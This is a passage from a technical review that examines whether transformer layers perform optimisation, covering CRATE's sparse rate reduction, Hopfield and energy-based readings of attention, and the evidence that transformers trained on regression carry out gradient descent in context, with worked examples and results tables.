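In the example, every update leaves two opposite tokens on a line and changes only their length. If a normalisation step returned them to length 1, the rate would be 0.55 nats again in all four cases. CRATE normalises its tokens before each half of a layer, so the sparsifying half receives tokens of a fairly standard length however much attention has enlarged them.

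The rise in the random-data experiment may also be one of scale. Suppose the entries of the starting tokens have variance 1. Each subspace has 64 dimensions, so a token's score with itself is about 64, whereas its scores with the other 195 tokens scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 8. The softmax then gives a token almost all of its own weight. Each head returns the projections nearly unchanged, the six projections add up to the original token, and Z + MSSA(Z) is close to 2Z. Every layer would double the tokens and hardly rearrange them. (The derived formula would leave them almost where they were.)

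Attention can change the angle between tokens as well as their lengths. For example, if two tokens of length 1 are 60 degrees apart and a single head covers the whole plane with γ = 1, the rate is 0.66 nats. The layer as built raises the rate to 1.26 nats because it lengthens the tokens, but it also narrows the angle to about 40 degrees. After the tokens are rescaled to length 1, the rate is 0.61 nats, slightly lower than at the start. An exact gradient step of size 1 narrows the angle to about 36 degrees, and the rate after rescaling is 0.60 nats. In this case, the built layer and the exact gradient step change the tokens' directions in much the same way, but the layer lengthens the tokens while the gradient step shortens them. Subtracting the attention output instead of adding it leaves the tokens pointing in opposite directions. This also lowers the rate after rescaling, to 0.55 nats,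 but the exact gradient step doesn't move the tokens towards that arrangement.

A similar distinction reconciles Hu and colleagues' result with the theorem on attention-only networks in Buchanan and colleagues' textbook. Each layer of these networks enlarges the signal and leaves the noise unchanged, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves. The ratio also improved in a simulation with the ordinary softmax. But larger tokens take more nats to store at a fixed precision, so R^c also rises. Whether such a layer "compresses" therefore depends on whether the precision stays fixed or scales with the tokens.

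Yu and colleagues subtract the attention output in their decoder to "anti-compress" the tokens, whereas Hu and colleagues subtract it to compress them. Measured by the unnormalised rate, the example above supports Hu and colleagues.

CRATE's developers do not seem to have replied directly to this objection. Their 2026 textbook still presents the attention half as a compression step and offers the falling curves as evidence. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* also describes CRATE's attention as an approximate gradient step on the compression term. In the textbook, Buchanan and colleagues concede that cutting the series short makes sense only for tokens with a small norm, which they expect normalisation to provide. They also say that the approximation gets worse as the number of tokens grows, even if each token is normalised, and present the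 softmax as the remedy. Neither remark explains the missing shrinking term.

An experiment could settle much of this by measuring R^c just before and after the attention half of a trained CRATE, using the same subspaces both times and rescaling the tokens to a common size. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have reported such an experiment.

### The whole objective during training

Hu and colleagues also trained complete networks, with sparsifying steps and normalisation, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They used the working CRATE and three variants, and after each of the 12 layers they computed

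0.1 × ‖Z‖₀ + R^c(Z) − R(Z)

This is the sparse rate reduction objective with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

In networks with random weights, the measure fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and then rose, so the architecture improves the objective for most of its depth even before training. All four variants showed this pattern, including those whose attention should raise R^c and the one whose attention should lower it. So the overall fall is poor evidence that attention compresses.

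Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU in the sparsifying half does some of the compressing. The running example makes this plausible. If normalisation returns the tokens to 1 and −1, the ReLU replaces −1 with zero, and the rate drops from 0.55 nats to about 0.35 (taking the dictionary as the identity and ignoring the small threshold). The ReLU lowers the rate by erasing one of the two tokens.

The measure then got worse during training, rising at every layer in all four variants except the last few layers of one. Hu and colleagues interpret this to mean that the untrained layers compress too much and discard useful information, and that learning partly reverses this. If so, the network becomes more accurate by doing worse on the objective, which is awkward for a theory in which optimising that objective is the purpose of the layers.

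This seems to directly contradict Yu and colleagues' finding that training helps the layers to compress. Part of the conflict comes from what each group measured. Yu and colleagues looked at R^c and sparsity separately, on ImageNet, and asked whether they fall with depth. Hu and colleagues combined them with R, on much smaller images, and emphasised how high the total is at a given layer. Training could make a quantity fall more through the layers but leave it higher at every layer. With invented numbers, it might fall from 100 to 90 in an untrained network and from 200 to 150 after training.

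The weighting of the terms also affects the combined measure. For 196 tokens with 384 entries each, setting an extra tenth of the entries to zero lowers the measure by about 750, so sparsity may account for much of the curve. A disagreement about untrained networks remains. Yu and colleagues find that they optimise the objective poorly, while Hu and colleagues find that they optimise it rather well for nine layers. Plotting each term separately for the same model before and after training would show whether the sparsity count explains this disagreement.

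### Do more faithful layers work better?

If compression is what makes CRATE accurate, a version that compresses more faithfully should be more accurate. Hu and colleagues compared several versions on CIFAR-10, which differ only in how a layer uses the outputs of its attention heads:

| Version | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original concept: add attention, with the derived output matrix | 3.94M | 76.9% |
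| Sign flipped: subtract attention, with the derived output matrix | 3.94M | 81.5% |
| Fixed random output matrix | 3.94M | 80.7% |
| Identity output matrix | 3.94M | 83.2% |
| Transposed output matrix | 3.94M | 85.5% |
| Working CRATE: learned output matrix | 5.71M | 86.7% |

Flipping the sign added 4.6 points, and on CIFAR-100 it added almost 12, from 43.4% to 55.1%. Replacing the derived output matrix with a fixed random one helped nearly as much, and replacing it with the identity or the transpose helped more. The compression argument supports none of these three replacements, so their gains weaken Hu and colleagues' interpretation that the sign flip helps because it follows the objective more closely. The derived output matrix may be a bad choice when a layer adds its attention output, for reasons unrelated to the number of nats. Hu and colleagues list the sign-flipped version's weaker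 performance among the limitations of their study.

### Predicting generalisation

The objective might still help predict how well a model will handle new data, even if the model's layers do not optimise it. To test this, Hu and colleagues trained 64 models on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of four versions of CRATE, two batch sizes, two learning rates, two widths and two dropout settings (dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training). They stopped training each model when its training loss reached 0.01 and recorded its generalisation gap, the amount by which its loss on held-out images exceeded its training loss. They averaged the combined measure over each model's layers and checked whether models with lower values had smaller gaps.

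Kendall's tau quantifies the agreement. It is the share of model pairs in which the model with the higher measure also has the larger gap, minus the share in which it does not. For the half of the models with width 384, tau was 0.445, so the measure ranked about 72% of pairs correctly. At width 768, tau was 0.407, so about 70% of pairs were ranked correctly.

Both figures are higher than those for the more than 20 other measures in the comparison, though only slightly at width 384, where the inverse of the margin, which reflects how narrowly a model separates the right class from the others, reached 0.415. At width 768 the closest rival was a measure of how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights, at 0.337. Several measures based on the size of the weights had negative correlations. At width 384, the objective's tau was highest, at 0.714, when the models differed only in the version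 of CRATE, and it was −0.067 when they differed only in batch size.

Hu and colleagues describe a high tau as evidence of a causal relationship, which is too strong. The versions of CRATE differ in many ways besides their coding rates, and any of these differences could affect both the measure and the gap. The correlation is compatible with the finding that training raises the measure, because it was computed across finished models, not across stages of training one model.

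Adding the measure to the training loss comes closer to a causal test, because it changes the objective directly. Computing it for every layer takes a lot of computation, so the main experiment used only the last layer. The original concept gained 0.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100, and the sign-flipped version gained 0.4 and 0.5. The working CRATE gained 0.12 points on each. On CIFAR-10 that is 12 more correct answers out of 10,000 test images, a difference that chance could easily produce. When Hu and colleagues instead applied the penalty to a randomly chosen layer at each step, accuracy fell for all four versions, by 1.3 points for the working CRATE. An objective that governed generalisation should probably have a larger and more consistent effect.

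None of these tests carries over directly to a standard transformer. R^c requires one basis Uₖ per head, but a standard head has separate query, key and value matrices, and the rate can depend heavily on which one supplies the basis. For example, suppose the tokens are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a head's keys depend only on the first coordinate and its values only on the second. With γ = 1, the rate is 0.55 nats in the key subspace and zero in the value subspace. Hu and colleagues therefore restrict their conclusions to the CRATE family.

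## Does standard attention descend an energy function?

The coding rate in CRATE applies only to layers with one subspace per head. Researchers who take the energy approach start from the softmax formula that ordinary transformers use and look for a quantity, the energy, that decreases when the formula is applied. Such a quantity exists if the layer's matrices meet certain conditions, but ordinary training does not enforce them. Some researchers have therefore designed layers that meet these conditions by construction.

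### Attention as retrieval from a memory

A Hopfield network is a model of memory from 1982. It stores a set of patterns, and when it receives a damaged or partial pattern, it moves towards a similar stored one. Each move lowers an energy function whose low points lie at or near the stored patterns. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the idea to continuous vectors. For stored patterns x₁ to x_N and a query ξ, their energy is, up to a constant,

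E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ·ξ) + ½‖ξ‖²

The first term is low when ξ points the same way as a stored pattern, and the second stops ξ from growing without limit.

To lower E, they use the fact that the first term is concave, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere. A tangent to a concave function never lies below it. If we replace the first term with its tangent at the current ξ, the resulting function is never below E and touches it at the current ξ. Moving to the lowest point of this simpler function therefore cannot raise E. The slope of the tangent is minus the softmax-weighted average of the patterns, so the lowest point is the average itself:

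ξ_new = Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ, where pⱼ = exp(β xⱼ·ξ) / Σₘ exp(β xₘ·ξ)

This is the attention formula, with ξ as the query and the patterns as both keys and values. *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) points out that a gradient step of size 1 on E gives the same result. The gradient is ξ minus the average, so subtracting it from ξ leaves the average.

Suppose the stored patterns are 1 and −1 and the query is 0.5. If β is 4, the softmax weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so the update moves the query to about 0.96 and nearly retrieves the pattern 1. The energy falls from −0.38 to −0.50. If β is 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the query moves only to 0.46. The energy falls from −0.688 to −0.690, and further updates move the query slowly towards 0, the average of the two patterns.

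Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the number of random patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with the dimension of the vectors. They also prove that a single update comes very close to the right pattern if that pattern is well separated from the others, which matters because a transformer layer applies attention only once. In trained transformers, they find that heads in the first layers mostly average over all the tokens, while heads in later layers average over subsets. This finding does not depend on the energy, because the softmax weights already show how widely a head spreads its attention.

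### What the equivalence requires of the weights

The Hopfield update replaces the query with the average, whereas a transformer adds the average to the old vector. In the example with β = 4, adding takes the query from 0.5 to 1.46 and then to 2.46. The energy falls slightly, from −0.38 to −0.39, and then rises to 0.57. Dropping the ½‖ξ‖² term from the energy fixes this by making the addition an exact gradient step. But in this example the remaining energy keeps falling as the query grows, so it has no minimum, and only the layer's normalisation limits the growth.

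The learned matrices are a more serious obstacle. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) notes that the update gives single-head attention when the projection matrices are identities. To allow learned matrices, Ramsauer and colleagues run the update on queries and keys, then multiply the result by a value matrix. The energy then describes how a query moves among the keys but not the layer's output, because the value matrix can send the retrieved key in any direction.

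Alternatively, we can put the matrices inside the energy. The score between a token x and another token xⱼ is x·(Axⱼ), where A stands for QᵀK. If β is 1 and the other tokens stay fixed, a gradient step on −log Σⱼ exp(x·Axⱼ) adds the softmax-weighted average of the vectors Axⱼ to x. The layer takes this step only if its value matrix is also A. (In a layer with several heads, "value matrix" here includes the head's part of the output matrix.) A standard head learns its value matrix separately from A, so the two need not match.

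If V doesn't match Q and K, a head may have no energy function. Suppose the fixed tokens are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and Q and K are identity matrices. If V is also the identity, a query moves outwards and its energy falls. If V instead turns every vector by 90 degrees, the query moves at right angles to the gradient. In very small steps, it circles the origin and returns to where it started, so no function of its position can fall throughout the motion.

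In two or more dimensions, if A is invertible, the attention output is the gradient of an energy for every set of fixed tokens only if the value matrix is a multiple of A. This is because the derivatives of a gradient form a symmetric matrix, and no other value matrix guarantees this symmetry. The multiple must also be positive, since a negative one makes the layer climb the energy.

Zimin and colleagues avoid the requirement by treating the value matrix as a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales and redirects a gradient step. But if A is invertible, any value matrix equals PA for some P, so without a check on P, the description fits every such head, including the one that goes in circles. It implies descent only if P never turns a vector by more than 90 degrees and the steps are small.

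### When every token moves

The stored patterns in a Hopfield network stay fixed, but self-attention updates all the tokens at once. Yang and colleagues raise this objection to the Hopfield account in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, and list it among four obstacles to finding an energy function for a whole transformer. The others are that attention alternates with an MLP, that the MLP contains a nonlinear function, and that the learned matrices need not be symmetric.

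When a token moves, it changes its own scores and those of every token that attends to it. A single energy for all the tokens has to account for both effects, which is easiest if any two tokens influence each other equally. Softmax weights are usually not symmetric, even when the scores are. For example, with tokens (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and identity query and key matrices, the score between the first and third tokens is 1 in both directions, but the first token's weight on the third is 0.42, while the third's weight on the first is 0.21. The third token has higher scores overall, so the softmax divides its exponentiated scores by a larger total.

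In *Sinkformers*, Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021) replace the softmax with Sinkhorn's algorithm, which rescales the rows and columns of the weight matrix in turn until every row and column sums to 1. In the example, the first and third tokens then give each other a weight of 0.29. They prove that attention with these weights follows a gradient flow of an energy defined on the whole set of tokens. A gradient flow is the smooth path that gradient descent traces as its steps become very small. They also prove that softmax attention does not follow such a flow. The proofs assume a single head, no MLP, the same weights in every layer, infinitely many layers, a symmetric A and a value matrix equal to −A. Because of the minus sign, tokens move to lower their scores with one another, whereas in the Hopfield account a query moves to raise them.

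Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues, whose work Zimin and colleagues build on, describe softmax attention as a gradient flow. This is compatible with Sander and colleagues' result that it is not one under a standard measure of distance between sets of tokens. The gradient of the sum of exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) over all pairs of tokens, taken with respect to token i, points in the same direction as the softmax average. But softmax divides this gradient by a total that differs from token to token, so each token moves in the direction of its gradient at its own speed. These unequal speeds prevent the motion from being a gradient flow under the measure Sander and colleagues use, and Geshkovski and colleagues change the measure to allow for them.

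When the query, key and value matrices are the identity in every layer, softmax attention increases this sum, and the tokens gather into clusters. For example, suppose two tokens of length 1 start 60 degrees apart and are rescaled to length 1 after each layer. The angle between them shrinks to about 40 degrees after one layer, 23 after two and 12 after three. If the value matrix is instead minus the identity, the tokens point in opposite directions after one layer. So the clustering theory describes what attention tends to do when its weights don't counteract clustering. Whether the weights of trained models do so is a separate question.

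Sander and colleagues also give some evidence about ordinary trained transformers. In models for images, translation and 3D shapes, most columns of the softmax weights came to sum to nearly 1 during training, although nothing in the architecture required it. This brings the models closer to the Sinkhorn case, but column sums near 1 are weak evidence of mutual influence. If three tokens were arranged in a ring and each attended only to the next, every row and column would sum to 1, but no influence would be mutual.

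The condition is also useless for models that generate text. In these models, the first token can attend only to itself, which uses up its column's total of 1, so the second token cannot attend to the first. The same reasoning applies to each later token, so every token attends only to itself. Where tokens can attend in both directions, Sinkhorn weights may be a good design. Sander and colleagues report that they gave higher accuracy than softmax weights on shape classification, image classification, sentiment analysis and translation.

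### Alternating with an MLP

Yang and colleagues propose an energy over all the tokens, with two terms. The first sums −exp(−½‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) over every pair of tokens and is lowest when the tokens are close together. The second sums half the squared length of each token. If all the tokens have the same length, replacing every token at once with a softmax-weighted average of the tokens never raises this energy. The update has no value matrix, and its simplest form has no residual connection.

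They give the MLP its own energy and ask whether alternating between attention and the MLP lowers the sum of the two energies. It does not always do so, because a step that lowers one energy can raise the other. Suppose attention lowers ½(y − 1)² and the MLP lowers ½(y + 1)², each by gradient descent with a step size of 0.5. The sum is lowest at y = 0. Starting from y = 4, the attention step moves y to 2.5 and the MLP step moves it to 0.75, so the sum falls from 17 to about 1.6. Starting from y = 0, the same steps move y to 0.5 and then to −0.25, so the sum rises from 1 to about 1.06. Repeating the two steps brings y towards −⅓ instead of the minimum at 0.

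Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the combined energy falls as long as the tokens are outside a ball around a certain optimum. The proof gives no guarantee inside the ball, but smaller steps shrink it. With a ReLU added, the result requires a further condition on where the tokens are. Yang and colleagues acknowledge these conditions are hard to verify on real data.

So they measured the energy instead, in 12-layer transformers with symmetric weights that classified the sentiment of film reviews. Averaged over 200 test samples, it fell at every layer, both with random weights and after 2,000 training steps. For the trained networks, they changed one term of the energy to hold tokens near their starting positions instead of near zero. The energy fell even though they could not check the conditions, which supports their mathematics. But because it also fell in random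 networks, the decrease reflects the architecture more than anything the model learned. The networks also had the required symmetry built in, so the measurements provide little evidence about transformers without it.

### How symmetric are trained models?

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, measured the symmetry of A in many pretrained models. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. The symmetric part gives two tokens the same score in both directions, while the antisymmetric part gives them scores of equal size but opposite sign. Their symmetry score is positive if the symmetric part is larger and negative if the antisymmetric part is. In a random matrix the two parts are about equal, so the symmetry score is near zero before training.

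Saponati and colleagues found that A was consistently more symmetric in encoder-only models than in decoder-only models. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, learn to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. Decoder-only models, such as GPT, Llama and Mistral, learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. The difference also appeared in models for images and audio, and in 12-layer models that the researchers trained themselves. They argue that filling in words uses each pair of tokens in both directions, so the pair adds a nearly symmetric term to A during training, while next-token prediction uses the pair in only one direction. Encoder-only models also learned faster and reached higher accuracy when A was symmetric at the start of training.

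A single energy for the whole set of tokens is therefore more plausible for encoder-only models than for the decoder-only models that generate text. The evidence for encoders is still partial, because their query-key matrices only tend towards symmetry, while the proofs assume exact symmetry. The score also covers only the query-key matrix, so a head could score as perfectly symmetric even if its value matrix turned every vector by 90 degrees.

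The asymmetry of decoder-only models doesn't rule out a more limited kind of energy. If each token has its own energy and treats the other tokens as fixed, A can be any matrix, as in the derivation with −log Σⱼ exp(x·Axⱼ) above. The value matrix must then match A. The symmetry score does not test this, but comparing the two matrices head by head would.

A separate energy for each token is also easier to combine with text generation than a shared one. The Energy Transformer (2023) has one energy for a whole sequence and lowers it to fill in hidden parts of an image or graph. Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, explain that this energy is no longer guaranteed to fall if tokens can attend only to earlier ones. To descend a shared energy, each token's update must account for its effect on all the other tokens, and the restriction removes the information about later ones.

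The weakness of separate energies is that they change from layer to layer. An update may lower a token's energy in one layer, but the earlier tokens move too, and the token's energy given their new positions may be higher than before. So even if every layer takes a gradient step, the energy can still rise and fall across the network.

### Reading the standard layer as a gradient step

Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, reinterpret standard attention using the Helmholtz free energy from physics. They treat the tokens as particles joined by springs. The free energy is the average energy of the springs minus a temperature times the entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. The weights that minimise it are softmax weights, and the minimum is

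F = −T log Σⱼ exp(−‖z − Whⱼ‖² / 2T)

where z is the token being updated, the hⱼ are the others, W is a learned matrix and T is the temperature.

A gradient step on F pulls z towards the weighted average of the vectors Whⱼ and also shrinks z itself. Standard attention does not shrink z, so Ren and colleagues remove the shrinking term by assuming that z and all the Whⱼ have the same fixed length. Under that assumption, standard attention is one gradient step on F if QᵀK equals W and the value matrix is a multiple of W. The Hopfield account needs the same match between matrices. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that practical layers do not restrict the value matrix this way, and suggest that the extra freedom may help a model find a better path. Replacing the free energy with a sum of squared scores gives linear self-attention, which has no softmax.

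They then built new attention layers by substituting other optimisation algorithms for gradient descent, and trained models of 30 to 160 million parameters on a small text collection:

- Momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step, made the loss fall faster than standard attention at every model size. Nesterov's method, which also computes the gradient at a predicted future position, was faster still.
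- A layer based on Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the energy to choose better steps, did worse than standard attention at every size. Removing its value matrix made it worse again.
- A simplified version of the Newton layer did about as well as standard attention, and slightly better at 77 and 160 million parameters.

Newton's method usually reaches a minimum in far fewer steps than gradient descent, so it should have done well if attention is useful because it lowers F. The test is not decisive, because the layer only roughly approximated the curvature, and Ren and colleagues attribute the poor result to the layer's complexity. The energy account also has no use for a separate value matrix, so it does not easily explain why removing that matrix hurt performance.

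Zimin and colleagues also read the standard block as gradient descent and then add momentum to it. They treat the usual order, attention followed by MLP, as a known way of splitting a step on two energies. In their tests, this order did better than computing attention and the MLP from the same input and adding the results. Their best model, YuriiFormer, combines the usual order with Nesterov's momentum method. The table compares it with a standard transformer. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. The models were given solved examples of both.

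| Test | Standard | YuriiFormer |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories loss, small model | 1.106 | 1.078 |
| OpenWebText loss, small model | 2.990 | 2.920 |
| OpenWebText loss, medium model | 2.758 | 2.702 |
| HellaSwag accuracy, small model | 30.0% | 31.8% |
| HellaSwag accuracy, medium model | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| ARC-Easy accuracy, small model | 40.5% | 42.6% |
| ARC-Easy accuracy, medium model | 45.4% | 48.5% |

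The gains are small but consistent. However, the stated model sizes exclude YuriiFormer's additional table of learned vectors, which sets each token's initial momentum. The table adds 38.6 million parameters (about 31%) to the small model's 123.6 million, and roughly 15% to the medium model. Some of the improvement may come from these parameters. Simpler momentum without the look-ahead was almost as good, with losses of 2.925 and 2.705 on OpenWebText. Zimin and colleagues describe the optimisation algorithms as design analogies and do not expect the algorithms' theoretical guarantees to carry over to transformers.

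### Building the energy into the layer

Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026) use the matching condition as a design rule in *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*. Each head uses one matrix for both keys and values and another for both queries and outputs, so its output is an exact gradient step on a separate energy for each token. They derive a similar rule for gated MLPs, the type in Llama models, in which the same matrix must expand a token's vector and return it to its original size. The new attention has about half the parameters of the standard version, and the new MLP has about two-thirds.

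They trained such models with around a hundred million parameters and compared them with Llama-style models of the same dimensions. Replacing only the attention had a small effect on perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Replacing only the MLP made perplexity worse, but widening the new MLP to the standard number of parameters made perplexity slightly better than the standard model's. A model built entirely from the new layers performed about as well as the standard one.

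Because each layer has an explicit energy, it can take several gradient steps instead of one. A second step helped consistently, and some models with two-step attention did better than the standard model despite having fewer parameters. Running an ordinary layer twice gave little or no improvement, so the gain does not seem to come just from the extra computation. This is probably the best evidence among these designs that the energy is useful. However, three or more steps gave no consistent benefit, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training through many steps. To perform well, the attention also needed an adjustable weight for each coordinate in the scores, which standard heads lack.

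These results show that making the matrices match reduces accuracy only slightly at this scale, but not that the matrices in standard heads come to match during training. If a model does equally well with and without the constraint, there is no obvious reason why training would favour weights that satisfy it. Rotary position codes, which many language models use, also complicate the derivation because they make the matrices depend on the positions of both tokens. Xu and colleagues used a simpler method that adjusts the scores according to the distance between tokens.

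Dehmamy and colleagues built NRGPT, a model that departs further from the standard design. It applies a single block repeatedly, so that each pass can be a step on the same energy functions. A matrix called the inference rate multiplies each gradient. Dehmamy and colleagues prove that a token's energy eventually falls if this matrix is a positive multiple of the scaling that the normalisation step applies. The proof goes through the tokens in order. The first token depends on no others, so its energy falls until it settles. The second token then has a fixed context and settles in turn, and so on through the sequence. A later token's energy can rise before the earlier tokens have settled.

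Dehmamy and colleagues checked this on nested arithmetic problems, using an inference rate that satisfies the condition. Over 30 passes, individual tokens' energies fluctuated at first, but all ended lower than they began. But they also say that the settings that guarantee descent do not necessarily give the best models. Their language model on OpenWebText made only 12 passes, which may be too few for all the tokens to settle.

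On that dataset, NRGPT had a loss of 3.47 with 90 million parameters, while a standard GPT with 124 million reached 2.92. Most of the gap seems to come from using the same weights at every step rather than from the energy itself, because a transformer that repeated one ordinary block 12 times, with no energy behind it, had almost the same loss as NRGPT (3.45 with 85 million parameters). A fixed energy requires the same weights at every step, whereas standard transformers give each layer its own.

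## Do transformers trained on regression run gradient descent on their prompts?

The idea that attention fits an implicit model to its prompt by gradient descent is easier to test than the energy accounts, because researchers can train a transformer only on regression problems and compare its weights with ones they have worked out by hand. Models with one layer and no softmax learn to perform a step of gradient descent. Larger models with a softmax seem to use some other procedure, which perhaps differs between models.

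### One gradient step written as attention weights

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave weights that make one layer of linear self-attention equal to one gradient step. Each example is a single token (x, y) that holds an input and its output. The query is the token (x, 0), because the model has to predict its output. If the inputs are single numbers, the matrices are

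Q = K = [1, 0; 0, 0]

V = [0, 0; 0, −η/n]

where a semicolon separates the rows, η is the step size and n is the number of examples. Queries and keys keep only a token's input. Values keep only its output, multiplied by −η/n.

The earlier line-fitting problem had the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a query of 3 and a starting weight of 0. Suppose we change the step size to 0.2. The slope of the loss at w = 0 is −5, so one gradient step moves w to 1, and the prediction is 3.

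In the attention layer, the query's scores with the two examples are 3 and 6, and the examples' values are −0.2 and −0.4. The sum of the values weighted by the scores is −0.6 − 2.4 = −3. The residual connection adds this to the query token, which becomes (3, −3), and changing the sign of the second entry gives a prediction of 3.

The minus sign is there for the sake of later layers. While the layer updates the query, it also turns the example (1, 2) into (1, 1) and (2, 4) into (2, 2). The second entries are now the errors that a line with w = 1 makes on the examples. A second layer with the same weights fits a line to these errors and moves the query's entry from −3 to −4.5. Ordinary gradient descent does the same. The slope at w = 1 is −2.5, so the second step takes w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. The network never stores w itself, only the effect of w on each token. (For this to work,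 the attention must not treat the query as another example, since its second entry is a guess.)

With a softmax, the layer no longer computes a gradient step. The softmax turns the scores of 3 and 6 into weights of 0.05 and 0.95, so the layer averages the labels 2 and 4 to get 3.9. If the query doubles to 6, a gradient step doubles its prediction, but the softmax average rises only to 4.0. Rescaling the values cannot make the softmax prediction double too. Several heads together can come closer to a linear function. In discussing von Oswald's experiments, *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) notes that softmax models typically need more heads to match the accuracy of linear ones.

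### What one-layer models learn

Von Oswald and colleagues trained one-layer linear models on random regression problems and compared their predictions with those of a single gradient descent step. They also compared the sensitivities, meaning how the prediction changes when the query changes, and found that these ended up pointing in the same direction. In these models the prediction is a linear function of the query, so two models whose sensitivities point in the same direction on every prompt are the same function apart from a scale factor. The match is therefore about as strong as behavioural evidence can be for this architecture.

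Three groups then proved in 2023 that it was no accident. Ahn and colleagues considered prompts whose inputs come from a Gaussian distribution and whose true weights are random, with no noise in the outputs. They found the weights that give a one-layer linear model its lowest possible error, and these weights carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Along an axis where the inputs have variance λᵢ, the best preconditioner multiplies the step by

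1 / (((n + 1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ)

With 10 examples and variances of 4 and 1, the scalings are 0.20 and 0.63. The layer scales the gradient down more along the axis where the inputs vary more, because the gradient is larger there. If every variance is 1 and the inputs have d dimensions, the step size is n/(n + d + 1) in every direction.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, reached nearly the same result for prompts with noisy outputs, and part of their proof explains why a gradient step is optimal. For such prompts, the most accurate predictor is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They show that the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implicit weights and the ridge weights, so training pushes the layer towards ridge regression.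 One linear layer cannot compute the matrix inverse that ridge regression requires, and a gradient step is the closest it can get.

The same limit applies when the rule is not linear. When a random neural network generates the outputs, the best one-layer model still takes a gradient step on a linear regression. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using any more complicated structure in the outputs.

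An optimum matters little if training never reaches it, as with the hand-built solutions for PARITY. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved that training one layer does converge to the optimum, although the shape of the loss could in principle trap it elsewhere. The proof assumes infinitely many training prompts, very small training steps and a particular kind of random starting point.

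The resulting model predicts much less accurately than least squares, however. With 20-dimensional inputs and 40 noise-free examples, the best step size is 40/61, or about 0.66, which gives an expected squared error of about 34% of the variance of the correct answers. Least squares would make no error, because 20 independent examples are enough to determine the 20 weights. Longer prompts at test time don't fully solve the problem, because training on 40-example prompts has fixed the step size. Even with unlimited examples, the model's prediction approaches only about 66% of the correct value.

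The proofs establish that training finds a gradient step, but they also suggest that it does so because the model can't implement a better algorithm. Extending the result to models with more layers is therefore risky. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that it might still extend, because a large language model has to handle many tasks at once and so may have little capacity for each one.

### Deeper models and GD++

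Linear models with several layers do better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did not exactly match the models' sensitivities, and proposed a modified algorithm, GD++, that did. GD++ takes a gradient step in each layer and also changes the inputs, shrinking them most in the directions where they vary most.

Suppose the mean squared input is 4 along one axis and 1 along another. Plain gradient descent uses a single step size for both. The best choice is 0.4, which leaves 60% of the error in the weights after each step. If GD++ multiplies the inputs by 0.6 along the first axis and 0.9 along the second, the mean squares become 1.44 and 0.81. Because these are much closer together, the best step size leaves 28% of the error. The layer changes the query's input in the same way, so the prediction stays consistent.

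One objection is that von Oswald and colleagues introduced GD++ after plain gradient descent had failed to match, and that GD++ has extra parameters that can be fitted afterwards. A close match to one algorithm in a large enough adjustable family is unsurprising. A match is also weaker evidence for the original claim if we broaden "gradient descent" to include the matching algorithm.

Ahn and colleagues answer part of this objection by deriving GD++ from the training loss. They proved that, for a linear transformer of any depth, the loss has points with a slope arbitrarily close to zero where the model carries out a generalised form of GD++. They then trained three-layer models on five-dimensional inputs with 10 examples per prompt, adjusting five matrices of 25 entries each. In five runs, all the matrices moved towards the predicted form, in which the distribution of the inputs fixes everything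 except one scale factor per matrix. The theory therefore describes 125 trained numbers with only five free ones, which is more than curve fitting. The steps also grew larger in later layers, which makes sense if the earlier layers had already evened out the inputs.

But the proof does not show that these points give the lowest possible loss, and Ahn and colleagues proved that the loss can have several points with zero slope. In their experiments the loss came close to zero, so the solutions were at least very good. Ahn and colleagues also set many entries of the attention matrices to zero in advance, which forced part of the structure.

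Even in linear models, the best algorithm can differ from textbook gradient descent in odd ways. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) studied two linear layers that share weights, with two-dimensional inputs. The best weights only rescale the gradient when the prompt has fewer than 15 examples, but also rotate it when there are 15 or more.

Turning away from the direction of steepest descent can help when both steps have to be identical. Suppose the mean squared inputs along two axes are 1.5 and 0.5. Two plain gradient descent steps of size 1 leave a quarter of the error along each axis. If both steps are about 15% longer and turned by 30 degrees, the second step removes all the remaining error. Whether this still counts as gradient descent is partly a matter of definition, but someone who assumed plain gradient descent would predict the wrong answers.

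The match weakens further with a softmax or MLPs. In von Oswald and colleagues' comparisons, the softmax models came close to gradient descent in some settings but did not match it. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald limited the claim of a mechanistic understanding to attention-only models and the simple problems in the paper, a much narrower claim than the one in the paper's title.

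### Least squares and second-order rivals

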